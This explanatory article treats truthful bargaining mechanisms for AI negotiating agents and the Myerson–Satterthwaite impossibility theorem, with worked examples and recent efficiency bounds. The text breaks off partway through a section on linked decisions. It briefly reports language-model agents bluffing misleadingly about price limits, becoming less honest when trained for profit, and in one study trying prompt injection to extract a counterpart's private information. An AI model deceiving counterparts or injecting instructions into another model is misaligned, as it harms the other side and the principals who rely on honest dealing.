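# Replacing bluffing between AI agents with truthful bargaining mechanisms, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit

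## Why agents bluff about price, and what a replacement must achieve

When a buyer and a seller bargain over a price, each has private information. The buyer knows the most she would pay, the seller knows the least he would accept, and each can get a better price if the other misjudges that limit. People and firms now hand some of this haggling to AI agents, programs built on language models that exchange messages and make offers on their behalf, and the agents face the same problem. Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory that Leonid Hurwicz began in 1960, treats the rules of an interaction as something one can choose. Economists in the field look for rules under which each side does best by reporting its limit honestly, and work out how many worthwhile deals still go through. Their central result for one buyer and one seller, which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in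 1983, is that in general no voluntary procedure can guarantee every deal worth making without an outside subsidy.

### Limits, shading and bluffs

Suppose two agents are bargaining over one item. Each acts for a principal, the person or firm whose money is at stake, and each knows only its own principal's *reservation price*, or limit, which is the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. Say the buyer's limit is $70 and the seller's is $40. Any price in between leaves both principals better off than no deal. The $30 difference is the *gains from trade*, and the price determines how the principals split it. If the agents fail to agree, the gains are zero.

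An agent can pull the price its way by *shading*, or making an offer less generous than its limit without necessarily asserting anything false. It can also *bluff*, making a false or misleading statement about the limit itself. *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) set five language models to bargain over groceries and found plenty of both. In one exchange, a selling agent with a limit of $1.29 asked for $1.95 and presented that as a fair price. A separate model, which could see both limits, graded honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). Agents that knew the other side's limit averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means claims that are misleading but technically true. Outright lies were rare. The American Bar Association's model ethics rules are also lenient about bluffing, since they ordinarily don't treat a lawyer's statement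 about what settlement a client would accept as a statement of material fact.

Agents bluff about price because the other side can exploit the truth. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, pointed out that a purchasing agent has to know what its owner would pay, and a seller who learns that figure can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer just below it and keep almost all of the gains. Secrecy alone doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. If a selling agent hides its limit but accepts any offer above it, Varian notes, a buyer can start at zero, raise its offer in small steps, and pay only a few cents more than the limit. Some agents also try to extract private information directly. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and according to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, one agent tried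 to get such information from its counterpart through prompt injection, which is text planted so that another model will treat it as an instruction.

The models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested were bad at exploiting what they knew. When only the seller knows both parties' limits, theory predicts that the seller takes most of the gains. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the uninformed buyer took 70% of them, because the informed seller conceded toward the buyer's aggressive opening offer. All five models showed the same reversal. It would be unwise to rely on this weakness, because firms have a strong incentive to train their negotiating agents for profit, and further training on profit made the agents stronger bargainers and less honest.

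### What shading costs

A simple example makes the losses countable. Let both limits be independent of each other and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and let both sides know this. Such a belief about where the other party's limit might lie is a *prior*. In half of all meetings the buyer's limit is the higher one, and in those meetings the average gap is $33.33. If every worthwhile trade took place, then, the expected gains per meeting would be

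½ × $33.33 = $16.67,

or one sixth of $100. Economists call this the *first best*.

Now suppose the seller has a limit of $40 and names a single price p, which the buyer can take or leave. A buyer accepts if its limit is at least p, so the seller's expected gain is (p − 40) × (100 − p)/100. A price of $40 earns the seller nothing, while the best price, $70, earns $9 on average. But at $70 the seller loses every buyer with a limit between $40 and $70, though a deal with any of them could have suited both principals. Without either agent saying anything untrue, the chance of a sale drops from 60% at a price of $40 to 30% at $70.

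The temptation does not depend on that particular procedure. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize for the public, uses the sale of a piano to show why. If the seller asks for slightly more than the lowest price she would accept, she loses only deals that would have earned her next to nothing, and she may get a better price on the rest. She therefore expects to gain by overstating her limit slightly.

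Buyer and seller can both shade their prices at once. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game in which the two name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the game's equilibrium for this example, meaning a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. On the $0–$100 scale, the seller asks two thirds of its limit plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its limit plus $8.33. A seller with a limit of $40 asks $51.67. A buyer with a limit of $70 offers $55, and they trade at $53.33. A buyer with a limit of $60 offers only $48.33, so they don't trade and they lose a possible joint gain of $20. The two trade only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. A worthwhile deal is possible in 50 of every 100 meetings, but only about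 28 end in a trade.

The language-model experiment provides less evidence about lost deals than about honesty, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues always drew the buyer's limit above the seller's. A deal was therefore possible in every trial, and the untrained agents closed between 97.5% and 100% of them. Training both agents jointly for profit still reduced total welfare. Since this measure counts the whole gap between the two limits when a deal closes and zero when it does not, the trained agents must have failed to close some deals.

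### Four requirements for a replacement

A *mechanism* is a fixed set of rules that turns the parties' messages into a decision about whether to trade and a payment. A mechanism that replaces haggling should ideally have four properties.

- *Truthfulness*, or incentive compatibility: reporting the true limit is each party's best choice. In the strong, dominant-strategy form this holds whatever the other party does. In the weaker, Bayesian form it holds on average when the other party is truthful.
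- *Voluntary participation*, which economists call individual rationality: a party that knows its own limit never expects to lose by taking part.
- *Budget balance*: the buyer pays at least what the seller receives, so the mechanism needs no outside money.
- *All worthwhile trades*: the item changes hands whenever the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's.

A rule that forbids all trade is truthful, voluntary and free, so the demand for worthwhile trades has to stand beside the others.

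Myerson and Satterthwaite put these conditions in a compact form. Write s for the seller's limit and b for the buyer's, and let the parties' only messages be reports of those limits. Two functions then describe the whole mechanism: p(s, b), the probability that the item changes hands, and x(s, b), the payment from buyer to seller. A seller with limit s who reports some number r expects to gain

X(r) − s × P(r),

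where X(r) and P(r) are the payment and the probability of sale, averaged over the buyer's possible limits. Bayesian truthfulness requires that r = s make this as large as possible, for every s. Voluntary participation requires that the result never fall below zero. The same goes for the buyer with the signs reversed. Using one payment function for both sides builds in budget balance, and getting all worthwhile trades means that p equals 1 whenever b is greater than s.

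### The revelation principle

Agents can still gain by bluffing when they report their limits in confidence to an honest broker, who orders a trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's reported limit is higher. Myerson (2007) shows this in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, with an example in which the seller's limit is $0 or $80, the buyer's is $100 or $20, and all are equally likely. A seller with a limit of $0 who reports it honestly sells at $50 to the $100 buyer and at $10 to the $20 buyer, for an average gain of $30. If the same seller claims a limit of $80, it loses the sale to the $20 buyer but sells to the $100 buyer at $90, for an average gain of $45.

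The *revelation principle* provides a repair that works for any haggling procedure. Gibbard found a version of it in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it later that decade. The construction works as follows.

1. Take any bargaining procedure, with as many rounds, threats and false statements as one likes, and any equilibrium of it. The equilibrium specifies what each agent would do for every limit it might have.
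2. Ask each agent to report its limit in confidence to a mediator, a third party that may be a person or a program.
3. Have the mediator work out what each agent would have done in the original procedure with the limit it reported, shading and bluffs included.
4. Carry out whatever trade and payment would have resulted.

Honesty is now an equilibrium because, as Myerson explains, an agent gains nothing by deceiving the mediator. Misreporting its price limit only makes the mediator play the strategy meant for a different limit. The agent could have played that strategy in the original procedure, where it was no better than the one the agent chose.

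Myerson and Satterthwaite apply the construction to the simultaneous-offer game. On the $0–$100 scale, the truthful copy orders a trade only when the buyer's reported limit b exceeds the seller's reported limit s by at least $25, at a price of (s + b + 50)/3. For a seller's limit of $40 and a buyer's limit of $70, the price is $53.33, the same as with the shaded offers. The seller would not do better by reporting $55, because the mediator would in effect enter an ask of $61.67 on its behalf. The seller could have asked $61.67 in the original game, but $51.67 served it better.

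The mechanism still orders no trade for the buyer with a limit of $60, even though both agents report truthfully and the buyer's limit is $20 above the seller's. The same meetings fail under honest reports as under shaded offers, about 22 in every hundred. A truthful mechanism can therefore eliminate false statements without recovering any of the lost deals.

The revelation principle also implies that if no truthful mechanism can achieve some result, no haggling procedure can achieve it in equilibrium, however clever the agents. Economists can therefore study only truthful mechanisms and still learn what any procedure can achieve. Myerson and Satterthwaite used this approach to derive a limit on bargaining in general.

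The truthful copy is still useful because the designer can choose which equilibrium to copy. The simultaneous-offer game has other equilibria with much less trade, and agents left to themselves may end up in one of those. But the designer has to know the equilibrium, which depends on the prior. The two thirds and the $25 are for limits spread evenly from $0 to $100. Varian took the principle to mean that a well-designed mechanism makes the secrecy of a buyer's limit much less troublesome, but that holds only as long as the mediator uses the report in the agreed rule, as promised, and for nothing else.

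### Rules for software negotiators

In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin proposed applying such ideas to software. They describe a standards meeting of designers from rival computer companies, who know that their programs will have to strike deals with one another. No designer can control how the others build their agents, but together they can set the "rules of encounter", and good rules would leave no designer with a reason to build an agent that lies. The designers might also want the rules to be simple to compute, treat all agents alike and work without a central decision-maker.

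One of their examples is a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers for each call. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, a carrier that could profitably charge 18 cents a minute will try 21, and will spend money guessing its rivals' costs. If the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, the carrier's best bid is 18 cents. When the second-lowest bid is 20 cents, the caller pays 20 cents. This works because several carriers compete and the caller has no maximum price to hide. When there is only one buyer and one seller, and each hides a price limit, there is no rival bid to set the price.

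Most of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's work concerned exchanging tasks rather than bargaining over money. Two postmen, for instance, can save walking by exchanging letters before they set out. In one case, a postman would walk 8 units alone and 4 on average under an honest division, but he can reduce this to 2 by hiding a letter. Their remedy is to pool all the declared letters and toss a weighted coin to decide who delivers them all. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) proves that no agent gains by lying under this rule in concave domains, where an extra set of tasks never adds more work to a longer list than to a shorter list contained in it. Outside such domains, agents can still gain from some lies, such as inventing a letter and writing it on the spot if challenged. How far a mechanism can remove the incentive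 to lie depends on the kind of bargain, and bargaining over price turned out to be one of the hard kinds.

Until recently there were few software negotiators to govern. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to its marketplace experiment Project Deal, Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Colliander reports that 201 people took part and that agents told to be ruthless did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to a stronger one improved results by about six times as much. The agents swapped books without setting prices, so these numbers do not carry over directly to bargaining over price. Still, if the stronger model wins better deals, people who can afford it will gain at the expense of people who cannot, a worry Vaccaro has also raised. A truthful mechanism would remove much of that advantage, because an agent's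 best move would be to report its true value, which takes no skill at haggling.

According to Colliander, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate, and in particular about how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. One idea was to have the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The newspaper relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, and Anthropic declined to comment.

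Project Swap also revealed a problem that no pricing rule removes, which is that an honest agent will still report the wrong number if it has misjudged its principal's limit. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, and Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to what the agents did not know about the people they represented.

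## How much honest trade is possible: the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, for one buyer and one seller, the four requirements cannot in general all hold, so a mechanism that is truthful, voluntary and free of outside money must miss some worthwhile trades. By the revelation principle, the same limit applies to haggling. The limit comes from the parties' incentives, so more computing power would not remove it.

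When both limits are evenly spread from $0 to $100, the best mechanism loses about 16% of the possible gains from trade. A proof from June 2026 shows that the best mechanism never loses more than half of those gains, as long as the two limits are independent.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns a single sale of a single item. Three conditions apply.

- *Independence*: a party's own limit gives it no information about the other party's.
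- *Continuous, overlapping ranges*: each limit can lie anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap. Nobody can be sure in advance whether a worthwhile trade exists.
- *Risk neutrality*: each party cares only about its expected gain in money, and the item is worth the same to it however rich it is. Without this condition full efficiency is sometimes possible, as Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show.

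Under these conditions no mechanism meets all four requirements, even if truthfulness is required only in the weaker, Bayesian form. The result depends on voluntary participation. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found Bayesian-truthful mechanisms that complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but a party that knows its own limit may expect to lose by taking part in them, and will then walk away if it is free to.

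Plenty of trade is still possible. In the simultaneous-offer game, for instance, every pair whose limits are at least $25 apart makes a deal. But no mechanism can guarantee a deal for every pair that would gain from one, including pairs whose limits are close together.

### A proof with two possible limits on each side

An example from Myerson's Nobel lecture illustrates the conflict. The seller's limit is $0 or $80, the buyer's is $20 or $100, and all four combinations are equally likely. A trade is worthwhile in every case except when the seller's limit is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

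The theorem does not cover this example because the limits do not fill a continuous range. If the seller's limit were $1 or $4 and the buyer's were $0 or $3, for instance, a fixed price of $2 would complete every worthwhile trade. In this example no fixed price works, because the $20 buyer will pay at most $20 and the $80 seller will accept no less than $80. To see that no other truthful and voluntary mechanism works either, suppose that one completes all three kinds of trade.

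1. A buyer with a limit of $20 gets the item only when the seller's limit is $0, which is half the time. On average this is worth ½ × $20 = $10 to the buyer, so voluntary participation caps its expected payment at $10.
2. A buyer with a limit of $100 always gets the item. If it reported $20 instead, it would get the item half the time, which is worth $50 less to it, and would pay what the $20 buyer pays. Truthfulness therefore caps its expected payment at $50 more than the $20 buyer's, or $60.
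3. A seller with a limit of $80 sells half the time, so it must expect to receive at least ½ × $80 = $40.
4. A seller with a limit of $0 gives up nothing of value when it sells. It could report $80 and receive whatever the $80 seller receives, so an honest report must also bring it at least $40.

The buyer pays at most ½ × $10 + ½ × $60 = $35 on average over its two possible limits. The seller must receive at least $40 whichever limit it has, so someone else has to put in at least $5 per meeting on average.

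A subsidy of $5 is also enough if the buyer pays the lowest limit it could have reported and still bought the item, and the seller receives the highest limit it could have reported and still sold it. Neither party can then improve its own price by misreporting, whatever the other does.

| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Gain from trade | Buyer pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
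| $0 | $100 | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| $80 | $100 | $20 | $100 | $80 |
| $80 | $20 | no trade | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | | **$35** | **$35** | **$40** |

We can also look at what the parties keep. The $100 buyer pays at most $60, so it keeps at least $40. The $0 seller also keeps at least $40. Each turns up in half of the meetings, so together the parties must keep an average of at least $40 per meeting, but the trades create only $35. Economists use the term *information rent* for the gain that a party with a favorable limit must keep so that it does not pretend to have a less favorable one.

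### Information rents and virtual values

With a continuous range, every limit has close neighbors that a party could imitate. Write U(s) for the expected gain of an honest seller with limit s, and P(s), as before, for its chance of selling. Suppose that a seller with a limit of $41 sells half the time. A seller with a limit of $40 could report $41, and it would then do as well as the $41 seller plus one extra dollar on each sale, or 50 cents on average. So U(40) must be at least 50 cents higher than U(41). The opposite lie, in which the $41 seller reports $40, puts a ceiling on the difference in the same way. The two bounds meet as the steps get smaller, and adding up the steps gives

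U(s) = U(s_max) + ∫ P(t) dt, with t running from s to the highest possible limit, s_max.

The integral is the seller's information rent. A buyer's rent has the same form, with t running from the lowest possible limit up to the buyer's own. Neither integral contains prices, so once the designer has decided which pairs will trade, the rents are fixed and changing the pricing rule cannot reduce them.

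The next step is to charge these rents to the trades that cause them. Let F(b) be the probability that the buyer's limit is b or less, and f(b) the density at b. If the designer lets buyers with limit b buy more often, the mechanism can collect up to b on each extra sale. But every buyer with a higher limit now has a more attractive lie available and must earn more for being honest. There are 1 − F(b) of those buyers for every f(b) at b itself, so the most that the extra sale can contribute to the budget is the buyer's *virtual value*,

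b − (1 − F(b))/f(b).

On the other side, buying from a seller with limit s costs its *virtual cost*,

s + F(s)/f(s),

where F and f now describe the seller's limit.

Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, pointed out that a virtual value is the marginal revenue of an ordinary monopolist. At a price of $70, a shop with a hundred customers whose limits are $1, $2 and so on up to $100 sells to 31 of them. If it cuts the price to $69, it gains a customer who pays $69 but loses a dollar on each of the other 31, so its revenue rises by $38. When limits are evenly spread from $0 to $100, the virtual value is 2b − 100, which is also $38 for a limit of $69, and the virtual cost is 2s.

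All the constraints on the budget now fit in a single condition. A truthful and voluntary mechanism can do without outside money only if the average of

p(s, b) × [virtual value of b − virtual cost of s]

over all possible pairs of limits is zero or more. Here p(s, b) is again the probability that the item changes hands.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved the converse. If the condition holds, and if sellers sell less often and buyers buy more often as their limits rise, then some payment rule makes the mechanism truthful, voluntary and self-financing. A designer can therefore choose the trades first and the payments afterwards. Bulow and Roberts show how to make the payments balance in every meeting, not just on average. However, a party may then have to pay even when no trade takes place, and truthfulness holds only in the Bayesian form.

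For limits evenly spread from $0 to $100, the bracket equals (2b − 100) − 2s, which is twice the amount by which the gap between the limits exceeds $50. The budget condition therefore requires the average gap among the trades that go through to be at least $50. If every worthwhile trade went through, the average gap would be only $33.33, so no mechanism can complete them all.

### What it would cost to complete every trade

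The size of the shortfall follows from the same numbers. Half of all meetings offer a worthwhile trade, and on average these trades fall $16.67 short of the required gap. Each dollar of that shortfall counts double, so the smallest subsidy that would pay for all the worthwhile trades is ½ × 2 × $16.67 = $16.67 per meeting. This equals the first best, which is the entire gain that the trades create.

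Bulow and Roberts explain this coincidence with an imaginary broker that stands between the parties and has to complete every worthwhile trade as cheaply as possible. If the broker knows that the seller's limit is $40, it must sell to every buyer with a limit above $40, and since it can't tell those buyers apart, it can't charge any of them more than $40. By the same reasoning, if it knows that the buyer's limit is $70, it must buy from every seller with a limit below $70 and pay them all $70. So when the $40 seller meets the $70 buyer, the broker collects $40 from the buyer and pays the seller $70. The buyer and the seller each gain $30, but the trade creates only $30 in total, so the broker has to cover the other $30.

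In general, the smallest subsidy is

∫ F_S(t) × (1 − F_B(t)) dt, with t running over the prices that lie in both parties' ranges,

where F_S belongs to the seller and F_B to the buyer. The integrand is the probability that the price t lies above the seller's limit and below the buyer's. It is positive everywhere inside the overlap, so the subsidy is positive too, which proves the theorem for all the priors it covers.

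The subsidy also depends on how much the two ranges overlap. If they coincide, the integral adds up the whole gap between the limits, and the subsidy equals the first best. If the seller's limit is evenly spread from $0 to $100 and the buyer's from $90 to $190, the ranges overlap by only $10, and the subsidy is $9.02, compared with possible gains of $90.02. The subsidy was small for a related reason in the example with two possible limits on each side. A broker who knows that the seller's limit is $80 can charge the buyer $100, because no buyer has a limit between $80 and $100.

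### The second best

If nobody will pay a subsidy, the designer has to decide which trades to give up. The largest expected gain attainable under the budget condition is called the *second best*. Bulow and Roberts treat finding it as a budgeting problem. The designer allows every trade whose virtual value exceeds its virtual cost, because these trades bring money in, then spends the surplus on other trades, starting with those that create the most gain per dollar of deficit.

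For limits evenly spread from $0 to $100, a trade with a gap of g dollars brings in 2g − 100. Trades with a gap above $50 earn a surplus, and trades with a smaller gap run a deficit. A $40 gap creates $40 of gain and a $20 deficit, while a $10 gap creates only $10 of gain and an $80 deficit. The best rule is therefore to trade only when the gap is at least some cutoff c. Among pairs with a gap above c, the average gap is c + (100 − c)/3. The budget balances when this average is $50, which gives c = $25.

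A gap of at least $25 comes up in 28.125% of meetings, and the average gap in those meetings is $50. The second best is therefore

0.28125 × $50 = $14.06,

or 84.4% of the first best of $16.67.

The simultaneous-offer game reached the same $25 cutoff through shading, so for this prior no truthful mechanism can improve on that equilibrium without a subsidy. The 22 worthwhile deals lost in every hundred meetings are nearly 44% of all worthwhile deals, but they are the least valuable ones. Their average gap is about $12, so losing them costs only $2.60 per meeting. A sponsor would have to put in $16.67 per meeting to recover that $2.60, and most of the subsidy would make the buyer and seller richer.

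Myerson and Satterthwaite give a recipe that covers many other priors. It puts a weight α between 0 and 1 on the information rents, and the item changes hands when

b − α(1 − F(b))/f(b) is greater than s + αF(s)/f(s).

With α = 0, this rule completes every worthwhile trade. The designer raises α until the budget just balances, which happens at α = ⅓ in the example. At α = 1, the rule is the one a broker would choose to maximize its profit if it could keep the difference between the two payments. That broker requires a gap of at least $50, so it arranges trades in only one meeting out of eight, and the total gains fall to $8.33, half the first best. The method requires virtual values and virtual costs that rise with the limits. Where they don't, the designer first has to average them over the problem ranges, a procedure economists call ironing.

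The example with two possible limits has a second best too. Myerson's solution always lets the $0 seller trade with the $100 buyer, at $50. The other two worthwhile pairs trade only with probability 5/6, at $20 when the seller's limit is $0 and at $80 when it is $80. An honest $0 seller then expects

½ × 5/6 × $20 + ½ × $50 = $33.33,

and if it claims a limit of $80 it expects ½ × 5/6 × $80, which is also $33.33. If the probability were any higher than 5/6, the lie would pay. A worthwhile trade now fails in one meeting out of twelve, and the expected gains are $33.33, or 95% of the $35 that full efficiency would bring.

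If a broker instead naively splits the difference between the reports, the agents have reason to bluff, and Myerson finds three equilibria. In one, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. In another, the buyer always claims $20 and the seller is honest. Both bring expected gains of $30. In the third, the $0 seller and the $100 buyer each lie 60% of the time, and the expected gains fall to $20. A truthful mechanism cannot reach $35 here, but it can recover between $3.33 and $13.33 of what bluffing would lose, depending on the equilibrium.

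### Never less than half

Other priors can push the second best below 84%, and for a long time nobody knew how far. The second best achieves at least as much as any truthful, voluntary and self-financing mechanism, so researchers looked for a guaranteed minimum by studying simple ones. One is the *random offerer*, in which a coin toss decides which party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) proved that it always reaches at least 1/8.23 of the first best, or about 12%. This was the first proof that some fixed share is always attainable. Fei raised the figure to 31.7% in 2022, and *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (Hartline, 2025) gave a geometric argument for that figure. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) had already shown that the loss is at most half when the seller's median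 limit is below the buyer's.

Blumrosen and Mizrahi had found priors for which even the best mechanism gets at most 2/e, or 73.6%, of the first best. The worst case therefore lay between 31.7% and 73.6%.

*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, June 2026) settled the question by proving that the second best is at least half of the first best for every pair of independent priors, and that no higher share holds for all pairs. This was hard to prove because the second best is itself the solution of an optimization problem and usually has no neat formula. The proof gets around this in six steps.

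1. Round the limits to a grid. A fine enough grid approximates any prior, so it suffices to prove the result for limits that are whole numbers.
2. Replace the budget condition with a price. The rule may run a deficit, but it pays a penalty of α for each dollar of deficit and earns a credit of α for each dollar of surplus. By linear-programming duality, the second best is the lowest score to which any choice of α can hold the best rule. It is therefore enough to find, for every α, a rule that scores at least half the first best.
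3. Iron the seller's prior, so that the seller's limit plus α times its virtual cost never falls as the limit rises. This leaves the second best unchanged and can only increase the first best, so it never makes the claim easier to prove.
4. Look for one rule that works against every possible buyer prior at once. A minimax theorem guarantees that this is no harder than finding a separate rule for each prior. And because the score is linear in the buyer's probabilities, the task splits into one inequality for each possible buyer limit.
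5. Build the rule from the lowest buyer limit upwards. Each buyer limit starts with the same trades as the one below it. If its inequality fails, add trades with the cheapest remaining sellers, and only as many as it takes to repair the inequality. This procedure gets stuck only if no suitable rule exists.
6. Show that it never gets stuck. Suppose it did, and take the shortest case in which this happens. Removing one step from the seller's prior always leaves a shorter case that also gets stuck, which is a contradiction.

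The number one half comes out of the penalty α. Jo (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, reworked the argument for each α separately and found that the guaranteed score is the first best divided by

C(α) = q × Γ(q)²/Γ(2q), where q = 1/(1 + α)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a very small α, the guarantee is close to the whole first best. At α = 1 it is 2/π, or about 64%, and it sinks toward one half as α grows without limit. So the bad cases are those in which a dollar in the budget is worth far more than a dollar of gains.

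Liu and colleagues also constructed priors for which the second best approaches half of the first best. Nearly all sellers have limits close to the top of the range and nearly all buyers have limits close to the bottom, so a worthwhile trade is rare. There is a small chance that the seller has the lowest possible limit, and an equal chance that the buyer has the highest. The best mechanism allows a trade only if at least one of the two parties has such an extreme limit, and in the worst case the trades it gives up are worth half of all the gains. This result depends on the order in which two parameters of the construction go to their extremes. In the opposite order, the second best approaches the whole of the first best.

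*From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) derives exact guarantees for more ordinary priors, and these are stronger. At any given price, a slight increase would drive away some share of the buyers who would still accept. If this share never falls as the price rises, as when limits are evenly spread, the second best is at least 72.5% of the first best for any seller. If each side has only two possible limits, the figure is 8/9, or 88.9%. Both numbers are worst cases, and the two examples above do better, at 84.4% and 95%. The paper also extends the guarantee of one half to markets in which many buyers and sellers look for partners.

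These guarantees are for the best mechanism for a given prior. Liu, Qin and their co-authors describe such mechanisms as often complex and brittle, because they depend on the exact prior. A simpler rule may achieve less than half of the first best. Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, constructed priors for which the random-offerer mechanism achieves less than 43.7% of the first best. The best known guarantee for it, proved by Bei, Wu and Zhou, is 1/e, or about 36.8%, so its exact worst case is still open.

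## Checking whether a case escapes the limit

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem covers one sale between one buyer and one seller, whose price limits are independent and can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges. Many real dealings break at least one of these conditions, so before settling for the second best, a designer should check whether the case allows all or nearly all worthwhile trades. Some exceptions depend only on the principals' circumstances, such as who owns the item, while others require agents with an unusual ability, such as placing large bets or proving what their instructions are.

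### Limits with a few possible values

Suppose the seller's limit is $0 or $60, the buyer's is $40 or $100, and all four pairs are equally likely. Every pair should trade except $60 with $40. No fixed price achieves this, because it would have to be at most $40 and at least $60. But the mechanism's budget is better than it was with limits of $0 or $80 and $20 or $100. By the same reasoning as in that case, the mechanism can collect an average of up to $20 from the $40 buyer and up to $70 from the $100 buyer, which averages to $45 across the two. That is more than the average of $30 the seller needs, whichever limit it has.

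One set of prices that works is $30 when the $0 seller meets the $40 buyer, $50 when it meets the $100 buyer, and $70 when the $60 seller meets the $100 buyer. The $0 seller then expects to gain $40 if it is honest. If it claimed $60, it would sell half the time at $70 and average $35. The $100 buyer also expects to gain $40 if honest and $35 if it lies. The other two types expect to gain $5 if honest and lose $20 if they lie.

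If the seller's low limit stays at $0, the buyer's high limit stays at $100, and all pairs are equally likely, full efficiency is possible as long as the seller's high limit is no more than $50 above the buyer's low limit. This example meets that condition because the difference is $20, while Myerson's example, with a difference of $60, does not.

The solution is truthful only in the Bayesian sense. A $0 seller that knew it was facing the $100 buyer would claim $60 and get $70 instead of $50. *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* (Othman and Sandholm, 2009) shows that no stronger form of truthfulness is possible for this pattern of limits without a subsidy. If honesty has to be best whatever the other side does, a buyer facing the $0 seller can never pay more than $40, and a seller facing the $100 buyer must always receive at least $60. A trade between those two would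 therefore need a subsidy of at least $20.

Othman and Sandholm also measured how often a case with few values escapes the theorem. They wrote the requirements as a linear program, which takes the possible limits and their probabilities and either finds suitable payments or proves that none exist. A designer can run the same test on any small example. When they drew the probabilities at random, about 85% of cases with two values on each side passed. The share was 97% for one set of three values a side, but fell to 26% for five and 0.1% for ten. When they rounded evenly spread limits to a grid, full efficiency was possible with up to four values a side but not with five or more. Some of the cases that passed did so because a worthwhile trade was unlikely.

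The condition concerns what the principal would really pay, even though an agent's mandate may well take only a few values, for instance if a firm authorizes purchases in three price tiers. If the principal's true limit varies continuously, restricting the agents to three possible reports does not help, because the revelation principle also covers procedures with coarse messages.

### Ranges that do not overlap

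If the seller's limit is certain to be below $40 and the buyer's is certain to be above $60, every trade can go through at a fixed price of $50. Neither agent has to report anything, so neither can gain by lying. The agents may still want to haggle over the price, but the designer can rule that out without losing a trade.

A small overlap between the ranges does little harm. In the earlier example of a $10 overlap, where the seller's limit is at most $100 and the buyer's is at least $90, a fixed price of $95 captures about 95% of the possible gains. AI agents can use a fixed price as easily as people can, since it requires nothing of them. But the designer must know the ranges, and a seller with another offer may have a limit well above its costs.

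### Shared ownership

The theorem also assumes that the seller owns the whole item. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) studied the case where the parties own it jointly and one must buy the other out, as when one spouse keeps the house in a divorce. They proved that equal partners can always get the item to whoever values it most, voluntarily and without a subsidy, if their values are independent draws from the same prior.

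A half-owner may end up either buying or selling, so unlike an ordinary buyer or seller, it doesn't know in which direction to shade its report. Overstating its value risks buying at a high price, and understating it risks selling at a low one. The partner who gains least from the procedure expects to buy as much as it sells on average, so it has no reason to misreport in either direction and needs no information rent.

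"Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently" describes a sealed-bid game for two equal partners in which the higher bidder gets the whole item and pays the other the difference between the bids. Suppose each partner's value for the whole item is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, a partner with value v bids v²/200. A partner with a value of $80 therefore bids $32, a partner with a value of $40 bids $8, and the first buys the second's half for $24. The buyer gains $16 and the seller gains $4. A partner with a value of $50 expects to gain the least from taking part, but still expects to gain $4.17.

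The partners form that expectation before anyone sees the bids. A partner who values the whole at $79 and narrowly loses to one who values it at $80 gets about 80 cents for a half it values at $39.50, so the partners have to commit in advance.

Shares need not be equal. Cramton and colleagues found that when values are evenly spread, two partners can reach an efficient outcome as long as neither owns more than 79% and side payments before the bidding compensate the larger owner. Efficiency is never possible with a single owner, so an ordinary sale can't escape the limit this way, but two firms that expect to compete later for the same asset could buy it jointly. The result is the same whether software or people place the bids.

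### Many deals between the same two parties

Two firms whose agents negotiate hundreds of purchases can treat the purchases as one large bargain. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proposed that each party report a price limit for every deal. The frequencies of its reports must match the prior, so a seller expected to have a high limit in half the deals can claim a high limit in only half of them.

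Suppose a seller and a buyer bargain over 100 items. For each item, the seller's limit is $0 or $80 and the buyer's is $20 or $100, independently and with equal chances. Jackson and Sonnenschein use this example, at a tenth of the scale, in an extended version of their work from 2004.

1. The seller marks exactly 50 items as $0 and 50 as $80. The buyer marks exactly 50 as $100 and 50 as $20.
2. For each item, the mechanism orders a trade if the buyer's mark exceeds the seller's, at the midpoint of the two.

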